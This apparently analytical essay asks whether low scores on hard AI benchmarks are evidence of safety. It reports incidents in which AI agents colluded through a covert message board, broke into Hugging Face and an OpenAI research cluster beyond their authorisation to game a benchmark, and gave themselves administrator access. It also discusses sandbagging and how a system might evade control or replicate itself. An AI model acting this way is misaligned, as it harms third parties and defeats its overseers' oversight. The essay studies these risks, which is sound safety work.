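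Anthropic sells access to its models, so it benefits commercially when they sound formidable. But the maintainers of OpenBSD and other projects fixed the flaws it described, which is good evidence that the flaws were real. Still, finding a flaw is not the same as carrying out an attack, and Anthropic was using the model for defence.

On Phan and colleagues' exam (HLE), Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with tools such as web search. Both scores are well below the experts' 90% but well above February's record of 48.4%. Mythos Preview shows that a model can have dangerous skills while HLE is unsolved, but not that a model scoring 5% could have them. ARC-AGI-3 would be a harder comparison, because every leading model scored below 1% on it when it came out, two weeks before Mythos Preview.

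### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to turn real software flaws into working attacks. It had made the models less likely to refuse such work, to measure the most they could do. Each agent was supposed to work alone on an isolated computer.

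Some of the agents had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared piece of OpenAI's software. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. About 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face.

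The agents already knew how to produce the answers that ExploitGym asked for, but they believed the scoring program would also check whether they had found each answer by the intended method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's version of the program did not check this, so the agents gained nothing on the test by breaking in. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents later also took full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Nobody had told them to do any of this, and some of them had noted in their reasoning that it was probably unauthorised.

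The evidence for this case is better than for most of the others. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand full records of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they disclosed whether it had removed anything important. Hugging Face had also detected the attack and disclosed it before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

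The benchmark comparison is much weaker. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just scored 7.8% on the simple games in ARC-AGI-3, took part in the break-in at the company, but Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, puts its share of the activity at roughly 5%. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role on 21 July, it called this model "even more capable" than Sol.

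The research model's scores on ARC-AGI and HLE are unknown and could have been high. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a separate test run in which another internal model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, used material left by earlier agents to give itself administrator access. Astra nearly solved ARC-AGI-3 within weeks. OpenAI therefore already had models related to Astra in July, and the one behind the break-in may have been as good as Astra at ARC-AGI-3's games.

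The public scores that month were no reason for comfort, whether or not the research model would have passed ARC-AGI-3. If it would have failed, then a failing model led the attack, which would refute step 5. If it would have passed, step 5 would not be refuted, but the leaderboard would be useless as a warning, because its best score was below 10% while a model able to pass the test was already breaking into other companies' computers.

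Sol played a small part in the attacks. Agents running on Sol repeated one of them and copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. They used what agents running on the more capable model had already found, so their actions don't show that Sol could have broken in alone.

ExploitGym is also a hard benchmark, and a far more relevant one than puzzle games. Sol completed 24.9% of its tasks within two hours and 33.7% within six, according to OpenAI's launch announcement. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of the company's models, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents' failure at the test was one of the causes of the break-in, because they kept trying when they could not succeed and their attempts became more and more reckless.

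### Cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had found them separately in recent months while testing unreleased models. The two companies informed the US government and sped up their own move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers and doesn't have these weaknesses. They now plan to finish in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

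HLE was still unsolved at the time. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a top score of 74.2%, with tools. The cryptographic findings don't prove that AI can threaten the internet's security before it can pass HLE, because the models involved are unreleased and their scores are unknown. They may have done better on the exam than any public model. Both companies' released models had also largely solved ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 by then.

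The danger was also limited. The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, Johnson (2026) reads the statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic collapse is imminent. Still, a discovery that makes two large companies replace their encryption years early is serious, even if nobody has misused it.

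Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) reports two new attacks that researchers found using Mythos Preview, a model that had scored 56.8% on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use.

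*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that the attack on HAWK is easier to verify than the claimed speed-up of an attack on AES. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the secret keys. For the AES claim, even with a computer-checked proof, experts have to confirm that the proof is about the right statement. So a model that failed more than four in ten HLE questions helped produce real advances in code-breaking, although people directed the research and nobody was harmed.

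### Were the harms too limited to count?

A defender of step 5 can reply that none of this was a catastrophe. The spies broke into a handful of organisations, the weapons safeguards were precautions, and the Hugging Face attack exposed a limited amount of data. Outside testing also suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities had limits. R&D World reports that METR concluded Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research work, and could not fully automate AI research. But METR was much less sure of its measurements than of this conclusion, and didn't regard any of them as robust. One estimate of Sol's time horizon was 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

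The reply is right about scale, and it supports a narrow version of step 5, in which "gravely dangerous" means able to cause a catastrophe. It doesn't support the broader idea that nothing urgent needs doing while AI fails the hard tests, because Anthropic and OpenAI both had good reason to protect models that were failing at least one of those tests.

The objection that people were in charge applies to only some dangers. A spying campaign in which people picked the targets is weak evidence that an AI system will act against everyone's wishes. But if the fear is that AI will help a small group start a pandemic or disable essential services, people would direct that catastrophe too, just as they directed the spying campaign. The danger of misuse depends on how much more harm people can do with the model than without it.

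The reply is stronger for AI that acts on its own, because no case so far combines a known low score, independent action and very serious harm. The Hugging Face attack is the only incident in the table that no human directed, and the score of the model mainly responsible for it is unknown.

The harms were also limited partly because people stepped in. Anthropic banned the spies' accounts and warned their targets. Hugging Face's security staff, using their own AI agents, detected and stopped the intruders. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public. Relaxing short-timeline priorities would mean cutting this kind of monitoring, security and restricted release. The small size of the harm is poor evidence that these measures are unnecessary, because they helped limit it, though nobody knows by how much.

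More monitoring might have prevented the Hugging Face attack. In late May, six weeks before the break-in, an OpenAI team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. The people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests.

GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence for step 5. In July, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, was below the Critical threshold for hacking. On 1 September, it announced that Astra had reached that threshold and that only trusted testers would at first get the model's most powerful hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. We would expect this pattern if the gravest dangers arrive only with systems that can solve the hard benchmarks.

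But this comparison covers two models from one company, and a model that is better at nearly everything will tend to be better at both games and hacking. OpenAI also made both judgements itself while, as Axios notes, it was trying to impress investors and reassure governments before selling shares to the public.

Even if the pattern holds for later models, ARC-AGI-3 gave no advance warning. At the end of August, the best score on its leaderboard was 30.2%. ARC Prize published Astra's result only after OpenAI had announced that the model was dangerous enough to restrict.

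## Do the gravest risks require the skills that hard benchmarks test?

A sceptic can accept that people do harm with models that fail hard benchmarks and still defend a narrower version of step 5. People who misuse AI choose the target, notice when something has gone wrong and change the plan themselves, so a model with one strong skill can be dangerous. In a loss of control, by contrast, AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop or correct them. Such systems would have to make up for their own weaknesses, which seems to take general ability. If hard benchmarks test that ability, low scores are a good reason to think that loss of control, at least, isn't close.

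This is the strongest argument for relaxing short-timeline priorities, but it applies to only part of AI safety work. It gives no reason to stop protecting model weights from theft or to drop safeguards against weapons, because those measures mainly address misuse.

### What a system would need

Accounts of loss of control usually assume that the system has five skills. The table shows how far each benchmark tests them.

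| What the system would need | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range planning: pursuing an aim for weeks, through many steps | None | Partial | None |
| Coping with novelty: handling countermeasures that its training never covered | Partial | Direct | None |
| Learning on the job: keeping and using the lessons of earlier attempts | None | Partial | None |
| Deception: hiding its aims and actions from the people watching it | None | None | None |
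| Research ability: inventing new tools or building a more capable successor | Partial | Partial | Partial |

An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle takes a person about five minutes on average, and the example grids contain everything the solver needs. The solver has to find an unfamiliar rule from very little data, which is part of both coping with novelty and doing research. But the solver only submits a grid, and doesn't have to carry out a plan or use anything learned from earlier puzzles.

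ARC-AGI-3 has a much better claim to testing skills that the gravest risks require. A player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, decide what the goal is and then plan a route to it. The designers also tried to make each game new. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, they treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. The benchmark therefore directly tests the ability to handle novelty, although only in small worlds.

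The games test only some of the planning and learning that a system would need to evade its developers. The designers intended people to be able to finish a game in about 20 minutes, and nothing in a game changes until the player acts. Evasion would have to continue for much longer, and the developers could act while the system was still working out what to do. Later levels of a game require the lessons of earlier ones, but those lessons are of little use in the next game.

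None of the three benchmarks tests deception, because there is nobody to deceive. Some objects in ARC-AGI-3, such as the patrols in the maze game, pursue goals, but a player doesn't have to give them false beliefs. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run its own code during the games, it saw no evidence that the model tried to break out of its sandbox, the sealed-off environment where the code ran. That observation is relevant to loss of control, but it isn't part of the score.

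HLE's questions are obscure, but each has a known answer and specifies exactly what to find. The exam tests some expert knowledge that is useful in research, especially mathematics, but it doesn't test whether a model can choose a good question, design an experiment or recover from a failed one. A system could seize control of a computer network without knowing anything about hummingbird tendons, and could look up many of the facts it lacked.

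HLE is the only one of the three benchmarks that AI still fails under every published set-up, and it is the least relevant to the risk of losing control of AI. ARC-AGI-3 is the most relevant to that risk, and models have now solved it when they can keep their reasoning between turns. The sceptic's argument is therefore weaker now than when ARC-AGI-3 came out.

METR treats the connection between benchmark scores and danger as an open question. Its *Progress Report* (2025) describes one programme of work on autonomous AI and automated AI research. The programme is meant to find better predictors of the abilities that could lead to loss of control, and to clarify how benchmark scores relate to real-world abilities.

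### Why adaptability might be necessary

Chollet's view of intelligence suggests that no collection of skills, however large, would be enough. If intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, a system that has many skills but learns slowly will fail when it meets a situation that none of them fits. People trying to regain control of an AI system would create such situations on purpose. They could cut its network connection, change passwords, feed it false information or move important decisions onto paper.

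The ARC Prize Foundation has a more specific account of what models lack. It holds that reasoning models can automate work in a field if the underlying model knows enough about the field and the field provides an exact way to check answers. Programming often meets both conditions. The Foundation argues that a model's reasoning depends on its knowledge, whereas people can reason in fields they know little about.

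Loss of control seems to meet neither condition. A model has no record of successful AI takeovers to learn from, and no program can grade a plan for deceiving a whole company. A system would also get few attempts, because each failure might alert the people it was trying to evade. Some component skills are much easier to practise, however. Hacking, for example, fits the Foundation's conditions well because an attempt to break into a computer either works or doesn't.

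An early experiment with ARC-AGI-3 supports the Foundation's view. The Foundation hired researchers to write harnesses using a few of the public games, then ran the harnesses on other games. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. Human strategies could make up for the model's lack of adaptability in games they suited, but they didn't enable the model to work out a strategy for a different game.

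Sceptics on the Effective Altruism Forum make a similar case based on learning speed. Their main example is AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind system that reached the top tier of players at the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated 971,000 human games and then played itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Even a human professional who practised 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have played for only about 23 years, so AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much play. It also stopped learning when its training ended, so human opponents could study its habits and adjust their play without it adapting in return.

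This shows that AlphaStar was slow to train, but a system trained slowly on vast amounts of data can still adapt quickly in use, at least in small worlds with fixed rules. GPT-6 Astra, for example, got through unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than people usually needed. ARC Prize found that it made up a compact notation for each game, with symbols for the objects, the controls and the next steps.

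A defender can answer that Astra's lessons were in its notes and working memory, and that the model itself retained nothing after the game. That is a real difference from a person, who gets better at a job over years. How much it matters depends on how far good notes can replace lasting learning, and 20-minute games are too short to show that.

The Foundation also wrote in April 2026 that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were "still well outside our reach". The later proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much a system can achieve in fields where a computer can check the answer. It doesn't refute the Foundation's claim, because mathematics is one of those fields.

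### How uneven ability could be enough

A system could be weak at one of the skills in the table and still be dangerous if it were strong enough at the others. Suppose that escaping control takes five stages. The system has a 90% chance of getting through four of them, but only a 10% chance at the remaining one, where it has to deal with something unfamiliar. (These numbers are invented.) Its chance of getting through all five is

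0.9⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 0.066, or about 7%.

If people notice the first failure and shut the system down, the weakness protects them fairly well. But if the system can make 20 independent attempts without anyone noticing, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.934²⁰, or about 74%. Real attempts would not be fully independent, since the same weakness could defeat most of them. Even so, how well a missing skill protects people depends heavily on whether they detect failed attempts. Relying on a model's lack of adaptability is therefore a reason to keep monitoring AI agents.

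Strength in one area can also reduce the need for adaptability. A system that is extremely good at hacking might read its developers' messages and learn about a countermeasure before they use it. It might run copies of itself on other computers, so losing one matters less. It might also rely on people it has paid or tricked to do what it can't, much as Claude Opus 4.6 relied on its harness designers for strategies.

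But repeated attempts don't help if the chance of success at one stage is zero. The system also needs some adaptability to recognise its own weakness and find a way round it. Uneven ability therefore weakens the claim that a dangerous system would need to match people at learning every new skill, but it doesn't show that a system with no ability to handle surprises could defeat people actively trying to stop it.

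### Could automated research supply the missing skills?

Even if loss of control requires an adaptability that current models lack, those models could help build one that has it. AI companies already use AI agents to write code, run experiments and monitor training. If this speeds up research enough, someone could work out how to build such a model much sooner than the past pace of progress suggests. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does most of the research.

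Models have become very good at the parts of this work that a computer can check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. At coding and optimisation, these models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

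AI models do worse where the work calls for judgement. METR had models design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR did rate newer models "borderline above the bar" at this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so a design can apparently meet its minimum standard and still be of no use to its researchers. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

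OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated that agents had completed 46% of the research tasks its staff gave them in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The results varied widely with the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) contrasts a 79% success rate at checking training runs with a 75% failure rate on complex code for running finished models. A computer can test much of that code, so a lack of automatic checks can't fully explain the failures.

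In September, OpenAI announced in an earlier post, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, people set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

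These figures measure how well AI does particular tasks, not how much faster research goes. The most direct estimate of the overall effect comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI itself was probably responsible for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would prevent the pace from rising further.

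Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclosed the redactions, but it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the forecasters Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call the assessment their biggest single reason for expecting a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would choose AI with no human researchers over the world's best researchers with no AI. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

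They start from METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of a doubling in pace, which in proportional terms means that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8). Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% in even their most aggressive model. After calculating the speed-up, they extended several trends, including the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does and AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing what to try. The simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Such a large, quick revision shows that the forecasters respond to evidence, but it is also a reason not to rely heavily on the new dates.

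Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such forecasts depend too much on tidy tasks. Naam compared the task length models should manage according to benchmark trends with the length they managed on real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The gap had grown between June and October.

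Critics have replied that Anthropic may be well ahead of the other two companies, and that some tasks employees give AI may be impossible. Both could explain part of the gap. But the gap is too large to treat a time horizon of 27 hours as the ability to replace a researcher for three working days.

The reply doesn't require full automation, though. If the breakthrough that adaptability requires would have taken ten years at the old pace, it would take five at twice the pace, even with people still choosing the questions. But this particular breakthrough might not come twice as fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and warned that the acceleration might not extend to other tasks. If the breakthrough depends on slow experiments or an unusual idea, faster coding could help much less.

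### Checkable work and the limits outside the laboratory

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. They point out that most tests of progress towards recursive self-improvement use checkable tasks, so the results could make it seem closer than it is.

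Their own project, CRUX, gives leading AI agents long, messy assignments. In an early test, agents carried out open-ended AI research and wrote papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. This is better evidence about research ability than any ARC-AGI or HLE score, because the task was close to actual research. It is still a first result, and the team plans to repeat the test with better models and software. METR's ratings of evaluation design suggest that open-ended ability is rising too. The gap between open-ended and checkable tasks could still be growing if performance on checkable tasks is rising faster.

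Kapoor and colleagues also expect people and organisations to limit the pace of social change from AI more than the models' abilities do. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but a new drug still has to go through years of clinical trials. Narayanan and Kapoor had developed this view in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI with electricity and the internet. They used "normal" to mean that AI could be transformative without being a separate, superintelligent species.

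These limits are more reassuring about some effects of AI than others. A hospital can't use a new drug until a regulator approves it, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends. A system that people had lost control of would not wait for approval. It might still be slowed by safeguards, such as a bank's rule that two employees must confirm a large transfer, or a power station keeping its controls disconnected from the internet. But these safeguards can slow harm only where someone has built and maintained them.

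Despite their doubts, Kapoor and colleagues don't argue for doing less about risk. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they test for recursive self-improvement to get early warning of it. They favour many kinds of defence besides making AI systems behave as intended, and consider society's resilience the most neglected. Someone who agreed with them might move money from research on AI models to hospitals' backup systems, but much resilience work is also useful if dangerous AI arrives soon.

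### What each side expects

The two views lead to different predictions about the next year or two. The middle column of the table lists what to expect if adaptability and open-ended judgement remain barriers, and the right-hand column lists what to expect if automated research gets round them.

| What to observe | If the barriers hold | If AI research gets round them |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers by AI agents working alone | Expert reviewers keep rejecting them | Reviewers begin to accept them, probably during 2027 |
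| Research jobs at AI companies | People still choose the questions and judge the results | By the end of 2027, a company could do better with AI alone |
| Performance on employees' real tasks | Stays far below what benchmark trends imply | Catches up with those trends |
| The pace of AI progress | Gains remain concentrated in coding and mathematics | The pace keeps rising, and other skills improve too |

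The ARC Prize Foundation also predicts that if a model's reasoning depends on knowledge and exact feedback, AI will take over one field at a time, as companies pay to collect the knowledge and build the checks that provide the feedback. Improvement should be slow wherever nobody has made that investment. If models instead become much better at work nobody trained them to do, adaptability is a weaker barrier than the Foundation believes.

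Some outcomes would fit neither column well. For example, research could continue at about twice its old pace for several years while people still make the main decisions and agents still write poor papers. Lifland and colleagues would then have been wrong about 2027, but agents could still gain the missing skills much sooner than a sceptic had expected from the old rate of progress.

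## Which low scores would be good evidence of safety?

A low score can be good evidence that an AI system is safe in one particular respect. If a model can't break into a deliberately insecure practice website, even with good tools and many attempts, it is very unlikely to break into a well-defended power company. An inference like this is sound if five conditions hold:

1. The task lies on the path to a named harm.
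2. The harm can't happen without the ability that the task tests.
3. The testers made a serious effort to get the model's best performance.
4. The model failed at something much easier than the dangerous task.
5. Testers repeat the test often enough to keep up with progress.

The harm has to be specific because nobody can test for "dangerous AI" in general. If the harm is that an untrained person uses AI to break into a water company's control system, testers can list the steps and check whether a model helps with each one. A benchmark's title is a poor guide to the harm it bears on. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared four benchmarks of how safely AI agents behave, and three of them ranked the same 18 models in different orders. On one benchmark, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have outscored five of 21 models, although all five could tell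 safe behaviour from unsafe to some extent.

Many harms can also come about by more than one route. A hacker who can't find a new flaw in a company's software may still get in with a stolen password, so a model's failure to find flaws doesn't rule out a break-in. Testers have to cover every main route or test an ability that all the routes require. They have to try as hard as a determined attacker would to draw out the model's abilities, because poor elicitation can make a capable model look incapable, as the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

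A low score on a test of dangerous tasks is better evidence of safety when the model fails by a wide margin, because a model that only just fails may succeed with a better prompt, or its successor may. Low scores on hard benchmarks are the least helpful, because a model can fail these benchmarks and still be able to do many dangerous tasks. The ARC-AGI puzzles, for example, are easy for people but may be harder than hacking for an AI system.

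Progress uses up the margin. Suppose the dangerous task is k times as long as the longest task a model can manage, and that length doubles every d months. The margin then lasts

d × log₂(k) months.

An eightfold margin is three doublings, so it lasts 21 months if the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every seven months. It lasts less than 11 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November 2026. Testers need to repeat the test well before the margin is gone.

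### How an inability argument works

Some safety researchers build these conditions into safety cases. They can argue that the system could not do the harm even without safeguards (an inability argument, the simplest kind), that the safeguards would prevent it (a control argument), or that the system could do the harm but wouldn't (a trustworthiness argument).

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents a model inability argument for hacking. It starts from the claim that releasing an AI system would create no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks, and divides attacks into familiar and new kinds. Because nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of, the developer handles new kinds by monitoring the system after release, with a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the system offline.

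For familiar attacks, the developer describes specific scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, a person without technical expertise uses the AI system to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer must test at least the easiest harmful scenarios. Goemans and colleagues reason that if the system can't help with those, it is unlikely to be a serious concern in the others.

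The developer then turns each scenario into tasks that a computer can mark. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the test-taker breaks into a prepared system and retrieves a hidden string of characters. One set tests finding flaws, and another tests exploiting them. To set the pass mark, testers measure how well non-experts and cybersecurity apprentices do with only an internet search. The developer has to show that the AI system can't raise a non-expert to an apprentice's level.

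Finally, the developer runs the tests, either with the AI system working largely alone or with volunteers using it. To simulate the most sophisticated attackers, testers should keep improving the prompts and tools, and retrain the model on examples of success, until further effort brings little gain. Retraining also gives some protection against sandbagging, because deliberate failure would be hard to keep up afterward.

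Goemans and colleagues list ways the argument could fail. Testers under commercial pressure might choose tasks the system does badly. A state's hackers might retrain it on a private collection of software flaws the testers don't have. A company might hesitate to withdraw a profitable product even after learning of a new danger. The researchers also suggest attaching probabilities to the claims, which the template treats as either true or false.

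The rule about testing the easiest scenarios can mislead if a system that fails at easy attacks can still succeed at harder ones. This is a bigger concern for AI than for people because AI abilities are more uneven. A model might fail at something an apprentice finds simple and succeed at something an expert finds hard. Still, the template has a large advantage over the argument from hard benchmarks because its users start with a harm and look for a relevant test, whereas someone who starts with a low ARC-AGI score has to find the relevant harm afterwards.

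### METR's assessment of GPT-5

METR applied this kind of reasoning to loss of control when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It looked at two developments that could lead to an AI takeover. In the first, AI makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast. In the second, which METR calls rogue replication, AI systems get and keep the resources they need to run without people, and evade attempts to shut them down.

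METR measured GPT-5's time horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 26 minutes at an 80% success rate. It concluded that neither GPT-5 nor a modestly better successor was likely to bring about either development. It defined "modestly better" as an improvement no greater than the one from o3 to GPT-5.

METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two checks on the result. OpenAI answered questions about how it had trained and tested GPT-5, and METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning. The review suggested that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, although it also caught many cases of cheating.

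In November 2025 METR repeated the exercise for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model, and described the steps more fully. It gave the model software tasks of different lengths and fitted a curve to the model's success rate. It estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

METR then estimated how good OpenAI's models could become in the next six months by projecting the trend forward with unusually fast growth and adding 60 days in case OpenAI already had better private models. The worst case was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours, and considered even 20 hours too low for catastrophe by either route.

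Its reasoning was that the tenfold speed-up would require AI to do nearly all the engineering with little supervision, because in at least some areas, checking and correcting AI-written code takes more than a tenth of the time a person would need to write it. Rogue replication would require AI to act reliably while police and fraud investigators tried to catch it.

METR also argued that its tests tended to overstate what AI agents can do. Agents could solve many difficult hour-long programming tasks and still make catastrophic errors in stocking a vending machine. In METR's trial with experienced programmers, early-2025 AI tools made tasks take 19% longer, although the programmers believed the tools had sped them up. Naam's later comparison of benchmark trends with real work at OpenAI and Google also suggests that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities.

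The conclusion held under several checks. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. Also counting cheating as success raised it further, to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper limit of 17.4 hours. The model also failed all five attempts at each of two projects that would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours.

Other parts of the argument relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR did not verify. OpenAI said it had not suppressed the relevant abilities, had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and had shared any technique it knew would drastically improve performance. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. A breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power could also have broken the trend.

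Even so, this is far better evidence of safety than a low ARC-AGI-2 score was. METR named the harms, explained why causing them would take long, reliable work, tried several ways of raising the score, left a roughly sevenfold margin between the model's time horizon and 20 hours, and gave the conclusion an expiry date.

### How the reassurance ran out

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported in March 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. That was still below METR's worst case, which had covered only OpenAI's models. But the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the measurement couldn't show whether the model's time horizon was below 20 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and the best models could already do most of the others.

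In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but by March thought this was much too low. In November, the best public models reached 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. METR had treated 20 hours as a safe upper limit a year earlier, so that limit is no longer reassuring. But METR had said only that 20 hours was too little for catastrophe, so passing it doesn't show that AI can now speed up research tenfold or survive on its own.

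The margin between 2 hours 42 minutes and 20 hours was 2.9 doublings, or about ten months at the latest pace, so METR's choice of a six-month forecast was sensible. Keeping the forecast up to date was harder, and METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists no evaluation reports on individual models between 19 November 2025 and 26 June 2026, a gap of about two doublings. METR did carry out a separate risk assessment exercise in February and March.

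The margin should also be wide because the measurements are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make the time horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. That is about four months of progress at the latest pace, so a model that seems to be at half the dangerous level may already have reached it.

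Better measurements are expensive. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. As models improve, testers need longer tasks to find ones the models fail, and longer tasks cost more to test on people.

Developers lost good evidence of safety earlier for biological weapons. When Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer rule out that the model could help someone build such a weapon, although it had not shown that the model could do so.

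*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) anticipated this change, expecting developers to begin with inability arguments and, as models crossed dangerous thresholds, to argue instead that the models' abilities would not lead to unacceptable harm. METR's current approach reflects the same shift. METR proposes to examine incidents inside AI companies, how much AI is accelerating research, and whether a company's own agents could do serious harm undetected.

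OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* provides some evidence of this newer kind. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This low score is reassuring, but it measures what the model did rather than what it was able to do. It is harder to trust because, as Bengio and colleagues note, models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

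### Five current tests

The next table applies the five conditions to five tests, using the most relevant harm for each. Two of the tests come from *Benchmarks*, a set of leaderboards from Surge AI, which supplies data to AI developers. DAYJOB: Tax gives agents professional tax assignments, and CoreCraft gives them jobs inside a simulated start-up. "Yes" under "Repeated?" means testers add new public models as they come out, but unreleased models may be better.

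| Test and best score | Most relevant harm | On the path? | Harm needs it? | Strong elicitation? | Margin? | Repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2: 91% | Loss of control | Partly | Unproven | Yes | No | Yes |
| HLE: 74%, with tools | Runaway AI research | Barely | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| FrontierCode 2.0: 49% | Runaway AI research | Yes | Probably | Partly | No | Too new |
| DAYJOB: Tax: 11% | Job losses in tax work | Yes | Partly | Partly | Some | Yes |
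| CoreCraft: 77% | Rogue replication | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes |

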